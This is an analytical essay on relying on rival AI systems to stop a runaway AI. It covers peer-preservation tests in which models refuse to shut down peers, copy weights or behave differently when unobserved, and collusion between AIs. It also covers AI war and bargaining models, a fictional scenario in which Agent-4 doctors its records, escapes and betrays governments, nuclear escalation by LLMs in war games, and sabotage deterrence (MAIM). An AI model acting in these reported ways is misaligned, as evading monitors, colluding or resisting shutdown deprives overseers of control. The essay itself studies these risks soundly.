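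In the replication, the Claude models sometimes refused the task openly on the grounds that shutting down the peer was unethical. A refusal delays the response in an emergency, but people know about it and can use another model as the counter-system. Kimi K2.5 was much less open. In 99% of the runs where it misbehaved, it acknowledged in its private reasoning that it was going against its instructions and justified doing so.

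Larger models may be somewhat safer. In the Qwen3.5 family, which runs from 2 billion to 397 billion parameters, peer-preservation fell with size, though unevenly. The replication suggests that larger models may have absorbed their safety training better, or may be better at noticing when they are being tested. More reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash worse and GPT-5.2 better, so having a counter-system reason more isn't a dependable remedy.

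Training can also change the form of the behaviour without reducing it much. Across three training stages of OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, the combined rate of misbehaviour changed little, from 16.3% to 17.5% and then 15.1%. The rate of copying weights fell from 9.1% to 2.8%, while the rate of behaving differently when unwatched rose from 0.7% to 5.0%. A developer that checked only for copied weights would have thought the problem was mostly solved.

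### What competition law offers

Competition authorities have spent decades dealing with rivals that secretly cooperate. In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) sort the authorities' methods into five groups (penalties, leniency for informers, monitoring and audits, market design, and governance) and ask how each might apply to AI.

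Leniency for informers is the most direct way to counter a secret deal. In 2016, the European Commission fined a cartel of truck makers 2.93 billion euros. MAN, which had revealed the cartel, avoided its entire fine of about 1.2 billion. Because only the first company to confess gets full immunity, each member has to worry that another will confess first. Idowu and colleagues propose the same incentive for AI systems. The first to report a plot and hand over its records would escape punishment and keep or improve its rewards, and later informers would get less. In the inequality above, this raises *w*, the reward for loyalty, and lowers *k*, since any partner might confess.

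Leniency for confessing would probably work better on companies than on AIs. The truck maker MAN was still in business after it confessed to joining a cartel. An AI that admits to having joined a plot has shown it is misaligned, and its developer would probably want to retrain or delete it. To get confessions, people would have to promise in advance not to do either, and then keep that promise to an AI they had good reason to fear. The offer also means little to a copy of the runaway AI, which may not care which copy survives as long as their shared goal does. And a disloyal AI could use the scheme to accuse a loyal one, so people should reward only evidence they can check.

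Responders could separate the counter-systems, so that none learns what the others have found or whether any has reported a plot. Container shipping offers a good precedent. Shipping companies announced planned price rises in public, which let each one see what the others intended, until the European Commission made them stop. Sealed bids work in a similar way, because a cartel member can undercut the others before they know about it.

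Blocking messages between AIs isn't always enough to prevent collusion, though. Idowu and colleagues cite simulations in which pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level just by observing one another's prices and adjusting their own. The programs didn't communicate, and no one had programmed them to collude. A counter-system and a runaway AI could reach a similar understanding if each noticed that the other was holding back.

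Audits could catch this by looking at results. Competition authorities use software to search bids for suspicious patterns, then investigate the worst cases. *Colosseum* (2026), a method for auditing groups of AI agents, measures how far their actions depart from the goal they were given, and distinguishes agents that only talk about colluding from those that do it. In a hunt for a runaway AI, auditors could similarly compare which copies several counter-systems remove. If one system keeps missing a group of copies that the others find, people should investigate it, even if its reports sound loyal.

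Penalties are harder to transfer. In one simulation that Idowu and colleagues describe, adding a penalty for above-average prices to the pricing programs' learning rule reduced collusion almost to zero. But the designers could see every price and knew which program had set it. With large models, it can be very hard to tell which agent was responsible or whether it meant to collude. A developer can also slightly alter a punished model and release it with a clean record. Cutting off an agent's tools or communications is more practical, but only if the counter-system runs on computers that people control.

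The easiest measure to borrow may be staff rotation, which regulators use to stop officials from getting too close to the companies they supervise. Models in the peer-preservation tests did more for a peer with a good record of cooperation. People could therefore regularly replace a counter-system, or clear its memory, before it built up a history with the runaway. The new or cleared system would lack what the counter-system had learned about the runaway's habits, so people would have to pass that on in notes they had checked themselves.

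## How a contest between AI systems could become a war

A counter-system that refuses every offer from a runaway AI becomes its opponent, and the two will fight where people live. Turchin and Denkenberger expect several powerful AIs either to share the world peacefully or to fight until one AI, or a small group of them, rules it. The fighting could be a cyberwar, an economic war of attrition or an armed ("hot") war, and it could change form whenever that gave one side an advantage. A counter-system might therefore start by deleting the runaway AI's copies and end by bombing data centres. Turchin and Denkenberger consider a hot war the most dangerous form for people because its side effects could reach the whole planet, as fallout and nuclear winter would after a war between superpowers.

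The AIs could kill people without aiming at them. Turchin and Denkenberger point out in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI* that AI hardware is often located where people live, and that some weapons, such as cyberweapons, can spread far beyond the fight. An AI hiding on many computers is also hard to hit precisely. An AI far ahead of its opponents might disarm them quietly, but one with nearly equal rivals has to invest more in plainly destructive weapons. This is a problem for relying on rival AIs as a safeguard, because any rival strong enough to stop a runaway AI could also make the fight destructive.

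A war could also start without anyone deciding to start it. In the "flash crash" of 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, partly because of high-speed trading programs. Turchin and Denkenberger think two military AIs in a stable standoff could similarly begin responding to each other's cyberattacks with stronger ones, and the escalation could get out of control in minutes or even milliseconds. People might not dare to slow the AIs down. Turchin and Denkenberger quote a 1959 novel in which Stanisław Lem imagined rival superpowers that each had to obey a strategic computer immediately, because any debate in parliament would let the other side get ahead.

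### People as hostages

A hostile AI could threaten to release a lethal virus unless a friendly AI backs down. The friendly AI would have to take this seriously because it values human life, but the same threat wouldn't work on an AI that doesn't. The friendly AI's loyalty to people can therefore endanger them as well as protect them. If it never gave in to threats, a rational opponent would have no reason to make any. But the opponent would have to believe this, and if it didn't, it might make the threat and carry it out.

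Even two friendly AIs might fight. One might care only about people and the other about all living things, or they might agree on the aim and disagree about how to reach it, as Christian countries did in the wars of the Reformation. Each might also suspect the other of lying about its goals. Turchin and Denkenberger describe two grim versions of such a conflict. In one, each AI threatens to torture people unless the other switches itself off. In the other, each builds a doomsday weapon that will go off unless the other surrenders, and since they can't both surrender, at least one weapon goes off.

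### The pull towards military means

Turchin and Denkenberger argue that self-improving AIs will tend to arm themselves whatever their final goals are. An AI whose goals cover the whole Earth, or have no end date, will clash with people and AIs that want something else. Its surest protection is power over them, so it needs ways to defeat them, and its rivals then need the same. Even a benevolent AI has to be able to reach everyone to protect them from other AIs. An AI with no interest in conquest still has to act like a conqueror until the contest is over, and it might never disarm, since a new rival could always appear. As a cautionary example, Turchin and Denkenberger cite the Soviet Union, which set out to improve workers' lives and spent a large part of its resources on the Cold War.

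The argument doesn't cover an AI with a limited task that will soon be finished. Its definition of "military" is also very broad, covering any means of killing an opponent or changing its will without negotiation. By that definition, a counter-system that deletes a runaway's copies is a military AI. So the argument gives a good reason to expect AIs to want weapons, but a weaker reason to expect AIs to use them. Turchin and Denkenberger themselves cite a result by Benson-Tilsen and Soares that rational agents trade and cooperate as long as that gets them more than taking things by force.

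### Why opponents usually settle

War destroys things that both sides want, so they should usually be able to find a deal that both prefer to fighting. The political scientist James Fearon explained in 1995 why they sometimes can't. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies Fearon's account to a conflict between people and AIs with roughly human-level power. Fearon's account wouldn't apply to a vastly stronger AI, which would have almost no need to bargain with people.

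In the basic model, A and B dispute a prize worth 1. War destroys a fraction *d* of it, and the winner takes the rest. If A's chance of winning is *p*, war is worth *p*(1 − *d*) to A and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to B. These add up to 1 − *d*, so a peaceful split can give each side what it expects from war, with *d* left over. If *p* is 0.5 and *d* is 0.2, each side expects 0.4 from war, and both should prefer any split that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6.

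This can fail if the two sides disagree about who would win. Suppose a runaway AI thinks it has a 60% chance, while the people facing it think it has 20%. With *d* still at 0.2, the AI won't accept less than 0.48 and the people won't accept less than 0.64, which together is more than there is to share. In general, no split satisfies both sides if each rates its own chances higher than the other side does and their estimates of *p* differ by more than *d*/(1 − *d*). That threshold is 25 percentage points here, and it is higher when war would be more destructive.

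Goldstein gives many reasons to expect large disagreements about who would win. People and AIs have never fought a war, so there is no record to learn from. Nobody knows how to estimate the chance of victory from a benchmark score, and AIs often behave unexpectedly in new surroundings. The two sides may draw different conclusions from the same evidence, and both have reason to bluff. People may also be overconfident, because many think of AI as a tool that nobody could need to bargain with. If people are certain they will win, then with *d* at 0.2 they will demand 0.8, and an AI that gives itself more than a 25% chance of winning will prefer to fight.

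In the first days after an escape, a developer can reduce its own uncertainty by testing its copy of the runaway.

### Attacking before the balance shifts

Two sides that agree about the odds may still fight if one of them can't trust the other to keep a deal, usually because power is shifting. Suppose a runaway AI, B, has a 40% chance of beating its developer, A, this month, but only a 10% chance from next month, when A will have a better counter-system. One unit of resources is at stake each month. Each side loses 0.1 units if they go to war, and the winner takes all the resources from then on.

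If only two months are at stake, fighting now is worth 0.4 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.7 to B. To keep the peace, A can give B all of the first month's unit. In the second month A could expect 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from a war, so it will leave B no more than 0.2. Peace is therefore worth up to 1.2 to B, more than the 0.7 from fighting, so the two can make a deal.

If ten months are at stake, B can expect 0.4 × 10 − 0.1 = 3.9 from fighting now. A can still give up the whole first unit, but from the second month it could fight for the other nine and expect 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 = 8.0, so it will leave B at most 1.0 of them. Peace is therefore worth at most 2.0 to B, which is less than 3.9, so B attacks. With these odds and losses from fighting, B attacks whenever four or more months are at stake.

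Both sides would do better if A could bind itself to give B 0.4 units every month. B would get 4.0 and A 6.0, compared with 3.9 and 5.9 in a war. But once A has its better counter-system, it has no reason to keep giving B anything, and B knows this in advance.

A gradual shift is much less dangerous. If B's chance falls by three percentage points a month instead of thirty at once, A can keep the peace over the ten months by giving B about 0.67 units in the first month and less in each later one. Goldstein worries that AI progress will come in jumps, because new abilities can appear suddenly as models grow and because AIs may start improving themselves. He treats people as the declining side, with a motive to strike before AI gets too strong, like Israel's motive for bombing an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. In a hunt for a runaway AI, either side could be in decline, depending on whether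 the runaway is gaining computers faster than its pursuers are gaining better models.

Some deals shift power between the two sides. If an AI agrees to have an off-switch, it can no longer resist if people break the rest of the agreement. If people agree to let it improve itself a little, it will be better placed to demand more. Goldstein compares this to bargaining over the Golan Heights, where whoever held the high ground would have had a decisive advantage in any later fight.

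### Keeping a war limited

If a war starts, the sides may still want to limit it. Goldstein gives an example in which each side gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if both fight without limits. If only one holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. A side has reason to hold back only if it thinks its opponent is more than 50% likely to do the same.

Human enemies form that expectation using obvious dividing lines, such as a coastline, or the difference between soldiers and civilians or between nuclear and conventional weapons. The economist Thomas Schelling called these focal points. Many of them work because both sides have something similar to lose. An AI may have no cities or civilians, and a biological weapon can't hurt it, so people would have little to offer in return for the safety of their own cities.

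Two AIs would have more in common with each other than with people. They might settle on a rule against attacking data centres, for example, since both need them. But such a rule would protect people only by chance, and two AIs that didn't care about people could keep to it while fighting with viruses or wrecking power grids.

Goldstein suggests several ways to make war less likely: better measurements of what AIs can do, limits on how fast they improve, trade between people and AIs, and a territory for AIs, perhaps in Antarctica, so that the two sides have a border to respect. Most of these would take years to set up, but people chasing an escaped AI may have only weeks. Measurement and limits on growth are the most useful for this safeguard because developers could start on them before an AI escapes.

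### Whether AIs could keep promises better than states

States can't be sure of each other's intentions, and a new government may abandon the last one's treaties. Some researchers hope that AIs will handle these problems better. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed that AIs could show each other their source code to prove that they will cooperate. Turchin and Denkenberger reply that an AI could fake the code. An AI built like today's systems would have to prove that the weights it showed were the only ones running on all its computers. Even then, nobody can yet tell from an AI's weights whether it is honest.

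An AI could hand over a copy of itself for questioning, which no head of state can do. The other side could put the copy in thousands of situations and see when it broke its word. The results would be useful evidence, though the copy might behave better if it realised it was being tested.

AIs, like states that change governments, may also fail to keep earlier promises. A developer can retrain or replace its model, and the new one may not keep the old one's promises. A runaway AI that improves itself has the same problem. Turchin and Denkenberger note that an AI that builds a stronger successor has to control something cleverer than itself, just as its own developers did. Until it can do that, its promises are reliable only while it stays the same, and a contest gives it a strong reason to keep improving itself.

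Each side most needs to know whether the other is secretly training a stronger AI. The answer depends on chips and electricity as much as on anyone's honesty, so AIs would need much the same inspections as states do. There is therefore little reason to expect an early AI's promises to be more reliable than a state's, though far more advanced AIs might be able to make more reliable ones.

### A contest from beginning to end

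*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, follows a contest between AIs through to a settlement. In the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, a fictional American company called OpenBrain was well ahead of the others, and in one ending it shut down its misaligned model, Agent-4, without a fight. The new scenario gives OpenBrain two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, that are only a month behind, and it lets Agent-4 fight back. It is still set in 2027, which its authors consider a leading possibility for the arrival of superhuman AI, though not their median forecast.

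By September 2027, Agent-4 is better than any person at AI research and hacking, and is secretly working against its developer, OpenBrain. It expects OpenBrain to find out, so it prepares an escape. It lets Chinese hackers steal its weights and hides the theft, because copying itself onto the internet would leave it with few computers and no allies. The hackers take it to DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, whose own model, Deep-1, is also misaligned. DeepCent tells Deep-1 to study the stolen model, but the two AIs agree to work together. They combine hundreds of thousands of copies in something like a corporate merger that makes each dependent on the other. Deep-1 soon becomes much more capable, and DeepCent renames it Deep-2.

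In October, a whistleblower reveals OpenBrain's worries about Agent-4. NeuroMorph merges into Elaris, whose model, Elara-3, is loyal to people. The American president orders Agent-4 and Elara-3 to test each other. Over a week, isolated copies run hundreds of tests, read each other's memories and look for signs of deception. Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 is misaligned. But Agent-4 has already doctored its own records, and it draws attention to everything suspicious in Elara-3's. The human experts find the results ambiguous. The president decides that Agent-4 is more likely than not to be misaligned and orders OpenBrain to shut it down. China also freezes its copies, but Agent-4 first sends its weights to cryptocurrency-mining sites and small cloud companies around the world.

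In November, Agent-4 publishes its weights and writes to the leaders of several dozen countries. It tells them that the United States shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance, and offers to help them catch up. The United States threatens sanctions against any country that runs Agent-4, and offers 15% of its own AI computing power, with access to Elara-3, to countries that let inspectors into their data centres. Many accept, but more than a dozen refuse, including Russia, India, Brazil, Iran and Pakistan. Agent-4 helps criminal gangs so that governments will want its help against crime. Some governments put it in charge of drones and missiles, and it hacks other governments' weapons. It also helps terrorists start making viruses.

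The runaway AIs Agent-4 and Deep-2 put their chance of taking over the world at only 10%, but they decide not to wait because Elara-3 has far more computing power and will soon overtake them. On 4 December, an Iranian drone swarm hits an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Russia and China warn that further American progress on AI could justify a nuclear response. Elara-3 advises the United States to make a deal, and the United States limits its retaliation to Iran's drone forces. Agent-4 and Deep-2 then contact Elara-3 directly and offer to leave Earth alone in return for most of the universe. Deep-2 gets 50% of space, Agent-4 gets 25%, and Elara-3 keeps 25% for the United States and its allies.

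The public part of the bargain is a treaty to halt AI development. The three AIs design a fourth, Consensus-1, to enforce both the treaty and their secret deal. It has to run on most of the world's AI chips, and making suitable chips takes nearly a year. Until they are ready, governments switch off about 90% of the world's AI computing power, and inspectors make sure nobody uses the rest for training. The economy suffers badly, but the treaty stays in force. Humanity eventually settles its quarter of space. The governments that trusted Agent-4 and Deep-2 learn too late that the two AIs had betrayed them.

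Many of these steps could easily have gone another way:

| Step | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Elara-3 is loyal | One of the leading companies solves alignment in time. The lead author is more optimistic about this than the rest of the team. |
| Deep-1 joins Agent-4 | Both are misaligned, DeepCent's monitoring fails, and neither AI can seize power alone. |
| Inspectors can detect Agent-4 | It has a "fingerprint" that it can't disguise. The authors call this highly uncertain. |
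| Nobody uses nuclear weapons | Neither runaway has broken into any country's nuclear command system. |
| The treaty holds | Governments have already invested in ways to check how others use their chips. The lead author finds collapse and world war plausible too, and chose this branch largely because it was easier to model. |
| Consensus-1 enforces the deal | The AIs succeed in giving it the goals they intend, although they aren't certain that they have. |

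Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, finds the sequence a bit too fast and too optimistic. He takes it seriously because similar things often happen in the exercises his group runs with human players. But he thinks the United States might have kept racing and won, or a third world war might have followed. The lead author was surprised that the story ended so much like *AI 2027*. He had first tried an ending without Consensus-1, then one in which it enforced a treaty that served many nations' interests, but both ran into problems. He can't say whether that reflects something about the world or a lack of imagination.

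The terms of the bargain show how much leverage hostages provide. In Fearon's model, a side with a 90% chance of winning should accept a quarter of the prize only if it expects war to destroy at least 72% of the prize. The AI Futures Project attributes the lopsided split to what each side cares about. Elara-3 wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause and, like the people it represents, prefers a small certain gain to a gamble. The runaways are willing to gamble because they expect to become irrelevant if they do nothing.

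The lead author lists two advantages for each kind of AI. An aligned AI tells the truth, which helps over time because facts eventually contradict a false story. It also has the support of people, who in this case give Elara-3 enough computing power to overtake its opponents. A misaligned AI can exploit any field where harm is easier to do than to prevent. It can also act without permission and break laws, while an aligned AI has to wait for people to decide.

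The scenario is fictional, so it can't show how likely any of this is, but it can help check whether the safeguard makes sense in detail. The result is mixed. One rival AI joins the runaway within days of meeting it. The other correctly identifies the runaway but can't prove its case, and never removes the runaway. Elara-3 protects people mainly by making an outright takeover unlikely enough to succeed that the runaways prefer a deal.

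### Language models in simulated wars

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) studied escalation by having language models act as the leaders of eight countries in simulated games. Each game lasted 14 turns, with each turn representing a day, and the same model played all eight countries. The five models tested included GPT-4, Claude 2 and a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. They chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade deals to nuclear attack. Some games opened with an invasion or a cyberattack, and others with no conflict.

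All five models escalated to some degree, often suddenly, and most did so even in games that began peacefully. They tended to start arms races and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. Rivera and colleagues warn that their prompts probably influenced the results. They had also written some of the countries as wanting to overturn the world order, which made conflict more likely.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) set newer models against each other in a nuclear crisis between two invented superpowers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of themselves, for a total of 21. Each turn, a model assessed its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action that could differ from its stated intention. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear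 war. Both sides moved at the same time, and the game sometimes replaced a nuclear-level move with a more extreme one to represent an accident.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when an accident escalated a lesser nuclear move to the maximum. Opponents reduced their aggression after only 25% of nuclear-level moves, so threats seldom worked. The models were also least likely to do what they had announced when the stakes were highest. Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time at low levels of conflict, but usually went further than announced once the crisis turned nuclear.

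GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all of them to the other models, but in games with a fixed last turn it used nuclear weapons every time and won 75%. Pairing a model with a copy of itself didn't reliably prevent escalation. Two copies of Claude reached nuclear use by the fourth turn, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without using a nuclear weapon.

The rules explain some of this. The side that took the more aggressive action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. The players could announce intentions but couldn't sign a binding agreement. In Fearon's model, such an agreement is the main way to avoid war. No model chose any of the eight concessions on offer, but conceding mostly meant losing territory. In the games about a rising and a declining power, the models always argued for acting before the balance shifted, as B does in the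 example above. However, the rising side's instructions included the line "this opportunity may not come again". The deadline result is harder to dismiss, although Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different storylines and that 21 games are too few for firm statistics.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, found that models chose nuclear weapons far less often. It tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation, and varied the country and the wording. Each model answered every question five times, for about 380,000 answers in total. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. The models threatened to use them more often, at rates from 8% to 22%.

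Part of the gap between the two studies arises because Payne counts whole games, which averaged about 31 decisions each. If a model had a 2% chance of using a nuclear weapon at each decision, independently of the others, it would use one in 47% of games. That is half the rate Payne found. The rest of the gap probably comes from the difference between answering a single question and playing a long game against an opponent who is also escalating. A hunt for a runaway AI would be more like the long game.

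Jensen and colleagues also found that the models were inconsistent. A model's five answers to the same escalation question all agreed only 43% of the time, and for 24% of the questions a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models chose a nuclear threat or attack 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. The study has no human answers for comparison, so we can't tell whether experts would have been more consistent. But an opponent can't easily predict what such a model will do, and misjudging an opponent is one way bargaining fails.

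In all three studies, the models played countries and followed the goals that researchers gave them. The results are better evidence of what an AI adviser or an obedient counter-system might do under pressure than of what a runaway with its own goals might do. Developers could study a runaway more directly by having one model play it and another play the counter-system, with a deadline, a chance to make binding deals and no reward for escalation itself. They would need to run each game many times and check whether the counter-system told its human overseers about every offer it received.

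## Threatening sabotage to deter a rival's project

States might stop a dangerous project by threatening to sabotage it while its AI is still in the data centre, rather than using a counter-system after the AI has escaped. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) suggested something similar in *TIME* in 2023. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), he called for an international moratorium on frontier AI. He said that if a country outside the agreement violated the moratorium, members should be willing to destroy its data centre by airstrike.

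*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a version that can start without a treaty. It is by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Under MAIM, a state that seeks dominance through AI must expect rivals to sabotage its project before it succeeds.

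### Why a rival would interfere

The argument starts from the claim that a state's superintelligence would threaten other states whether or not the state could control it. An uncontrolled AI could endanger everyone, while a state that kept control could use the AI to invent new weapons faster than anyone else could respond, and perhaps to disable its rivals' nuclear forces. A promise to use the AI peacefully wouldn't reassure those rivals, because nobody could enforce it afterwards. A rival therefore has a motive to stop the project even if it can't tell whether the state would keep control.

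In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say the threat should focus on an "intelligence recursion," in which AIs carry out AI research and development entirely by themselves. A small lead could grow very quickly at that stage, and human oversight would be at its weakest, so even allies of the state running it would have reason to worry.

Hendrycks and Khoja also think sabotage is feasible. Training a leading model takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to bury easily. Security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Since they wrote this, AI has become much better at breaking into well-defended networks.

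Spying comes first, because a state has to know what its rival is doing. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate, lists what might follow, in order of severity:

1. Cyberattacks on training runs and data centres.
2. Deniable sabotage, such as paying local criminals to cut cables or damage the power supply.
3. Frequent assassinations of leading AI researchers.
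4. Conventional missile strikes on data centres and the power grid.
5. Tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure.
6. High-altitude nuclear explosions, for their electromagnetic pulse.

Several proposed measures are meant to limit escalation. Governments would tell each other which projects they considered intolerable and how they would respond. They would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack killed fewer people, and would avoid fortifying them in ways that looked like preparation for a breakout. Over time, inspections and chips that report their location would replace some of the spying. The wider strategy includes keeping advanced AI away from terrorists and staying competitive with other states.

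MAIM resembles MAD less than its name suggests, because under MAIM a state acts to prevent an attack instead of retaliating after one. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Because of this difference, they argue, critics are wrong to judge MAIM by MAD's requirements, such as reliable retaliation. Rather than permanent peace, they aim to delay a destabilising project for some years, until states can reach an agreement they can verify.

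### A forecast and a recommendation

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang forecast that states will threaten to sabotage rivals' AI projects whether or not anyone recommends it. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, proponents of MAIM write that they "expect it will become the default regime". Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also advise governments to strengthen this arrangement, which they consider the safest path available. Someone could accept the forecast but reject the advice, for instance if they think sabotage is likely and will probably lead to war.

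Delaney breaks the forecast into three steps, with the United States in the lead and China as the saboteur. For the forecast to come true, China must first expect that an American superintelligence would leave it almost powerless, which Delaney puts at 70%. Given that, China must delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage (60%). The United States must then back down rather than risk a world war (60%). Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25%. The same estimates imply a 17% chance that China attacks on that scale and the United States refuses to back down, the outcome that most worries opponents of the advice.

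The first step depends on how large a lead can become. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, written with Delaney, Wildeford doubted that one state could get far enough ahead, since the United States and China seemed to be only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that recursive self-improvement could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. China might also expect to copy or steal whatever the United States develops, and so have no need to attack.

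Nuclear weapons might still protect a state that falls behind in AI. James Fearon argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that states could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If he is right, the weaker state could still deter invasion and would have much less reason to risk a war over a data centre.

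Governments don't yet seem to be following this logic, at least in public. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, finds that American officials assume the United States is ahead and can stay ahead. Most reports of Chinese official thinking, he writes, describe a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also find little sign that China is racing to superintelligence. They point out that the United States has repeatedly loosened controls on advanced chip sales to China, even as President Trump declares that whoever wins AI wins. A government that thought a Chinese superintelligence would threaten its survival would be unlikely to make it easier for China to buy those chips.

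This is evidence, though not conclusive, against the claim that MAIM already describes the world. Hendrycks and Khoja note that intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare ways to disrupt it, and a government would keep such plans secret. But a plan can't deter a rival that doesn't know about it, so the preparations could exist without deterring anyone.

### How likely sabotage has to be

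Suppose that success is worth 10 to a state, that a project its rivals sabotage costs it 1, and that staying out is worth 0. If the state expects sabotage to succeed with probability *p*, going ahead is worth

10(1 − *p*) − *p* = 10 − 11*p*.

This is negative only if *p* is more than 10/11. The threat therefore deters the state only if it thinks its rivals have a better than 91% chance of stopping it. If they would also impose a penalty of 5, such as heavy sanctions, going ahead is worth 10 − 16*p*, and the threshold falls to 62.5%. In general, the threat works if

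*p* > *V* / (*V* + *C* + *F*),

where *V* is the value of success, *C* is what the state loses when its rivals sabotage the project, and *F* is any further penalty.

| Value of success | Cost of sabotage | Further penalty | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 91% |
| 10 | 1 | 5 | 62.5% |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 99% |
| 100 | 1 | 5 | 94% |

A threshold of 91% is very hard to reach. Rivals have to notice the project in time, decide to act and succeed. If each of these is 90% likely given the ones before it, the chance of stopping the project is 73%. That is enough to deter a state that also faces the penalty, but not one that would lose only its project.

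The figures are also based on the assumption that a state loses nothing by staying out. If it fears that a rival will go ahead instead, and values that outcome at −5, the threat of sabotage alone cannot deter it, because it would lose only 1 even if its own project were certain to fail. With the penalty, the threshold is 94%. The word "mutual" in the name matters because a state is more likely to hold back if it believes that everyone else's projects are as vulnerable as its own.

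A penalty also makes mistakes more harmful. If a state misjudges a harmless project as dangerous, quietly corrupting a training run wastes its rival's time and money, but imposing sanctions or blowing up a power station starts a serious international crisis.

### What one state can see of another's progress

A state's chance of stopping a rival's project depends heavily on whether it notices the project. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives four reasons to expect that states will often fail to do so. Hendrycks and Khoja credit this objection to Jason Ross Arnold.

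A state can most easily watch a rival's computing power, chips and data centres, but progress can also come from better algorithms, new model designs or more efficient use of data. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which had cost far less to develop than leading American models and surprised senior American officials and many AI developers. A breakthrough may also happen so suddenly that it is over before a rival can confirm it. The work is spread over many sites, with at least a dozen American companies building frontier models. Spying can also provoke a crisis, since an agent who can measure a rival's progress can usually steal its methods too. A state that fears sabotage also has good reason to spread false information about its progress.

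Errors in either direction could be disastrous. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and recommend an attack. Or they might miss a new model design and do nothing until it was too late. If each side knows the other might attack on suspicion, each has a reason to attack first.

False alarms could easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose there is a 5% chance in any year that a rival is making a serious bid, and that intelligence agencies detect 90% of real bids and raise a false alarm in 10% of the other years. They would raise a correct alarm in 4.5% of years and a false one in 9.5%, so about two alarms in three would be false.

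Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence. States would spy on each other and misread the results even without MAIM. The transparency and inspections that MAIM recommends should reduce these errors. They also respond to the worry that a recursion might take only days or weeks, saying that most projections put it at months to years.

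This is a good defence against the charge that MAIM creates the problem, but it doesn't show that deterrence can work despite that problem. AI Frontiers notes that the tools for AI-assisted inspection don't exist yet and may arrive too late. Loss of control would be especially hard for outsiders to see. In 2026, OpenAI took almost two months to recognise that copies of its research model had got onto the internet, and a foreign spy would have had to notice what OpenAI's staff had missed.

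### Where the line is

A threat is also hard to obey if nobody knows what will trigger it. A nuclear launch is a single event, but AI development has no obvious equivalent, since even a recursion is a matter of degree. Delaney describes how a state could exploit this with "salami-slicing" tactics, adding a little computing power and training a slightly larger model each time, so that its rival never has a clear occasion to act.

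Hendrycks and Khoja reply that huge numbers of AIs designing the next generation without people would clearly justify disruption. They agree that a line at "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks) would be too vague to be useful, but they deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Courts also apply imprecise terms like "reasonable". If talks don't make the line clear, a small act of sabotage can show a rival that it has gone too far.

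The comparison with the power grid is imperfect because an attack on a grid is easier to recognize than the automation of AI research. A country knows when its grid has gone down, and a rival knows whether it has ordered an attack. Developers, however, automate AI research gradually and for ordinary commercial reasons. METR found that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic. People still direct that work, so it isn't fully autonomous, but a foreign government would find it hard to tell exactly when they stopped. An ambiguous threat can make a cautious state stay well short of anything that might provoke sabotage, but it does less to restrain a state whose companies are approaching that point gradually and don't see it as a threshold.

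### If sabotage only buys time

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, researchers at RAND, argued in a commentary on *Superintelligence Strategy* that sabotage may not be much of a punishment. A state loses its project whether it gives in to the threat and stops or ignores the threat and is sabotaged. In the formula, *C* is close to zero, so the state might as well try unless it is certain to fail. David Abecassis of MIRI similarly argued that an attack wouldn't hurt a determined rival enough to deter it.

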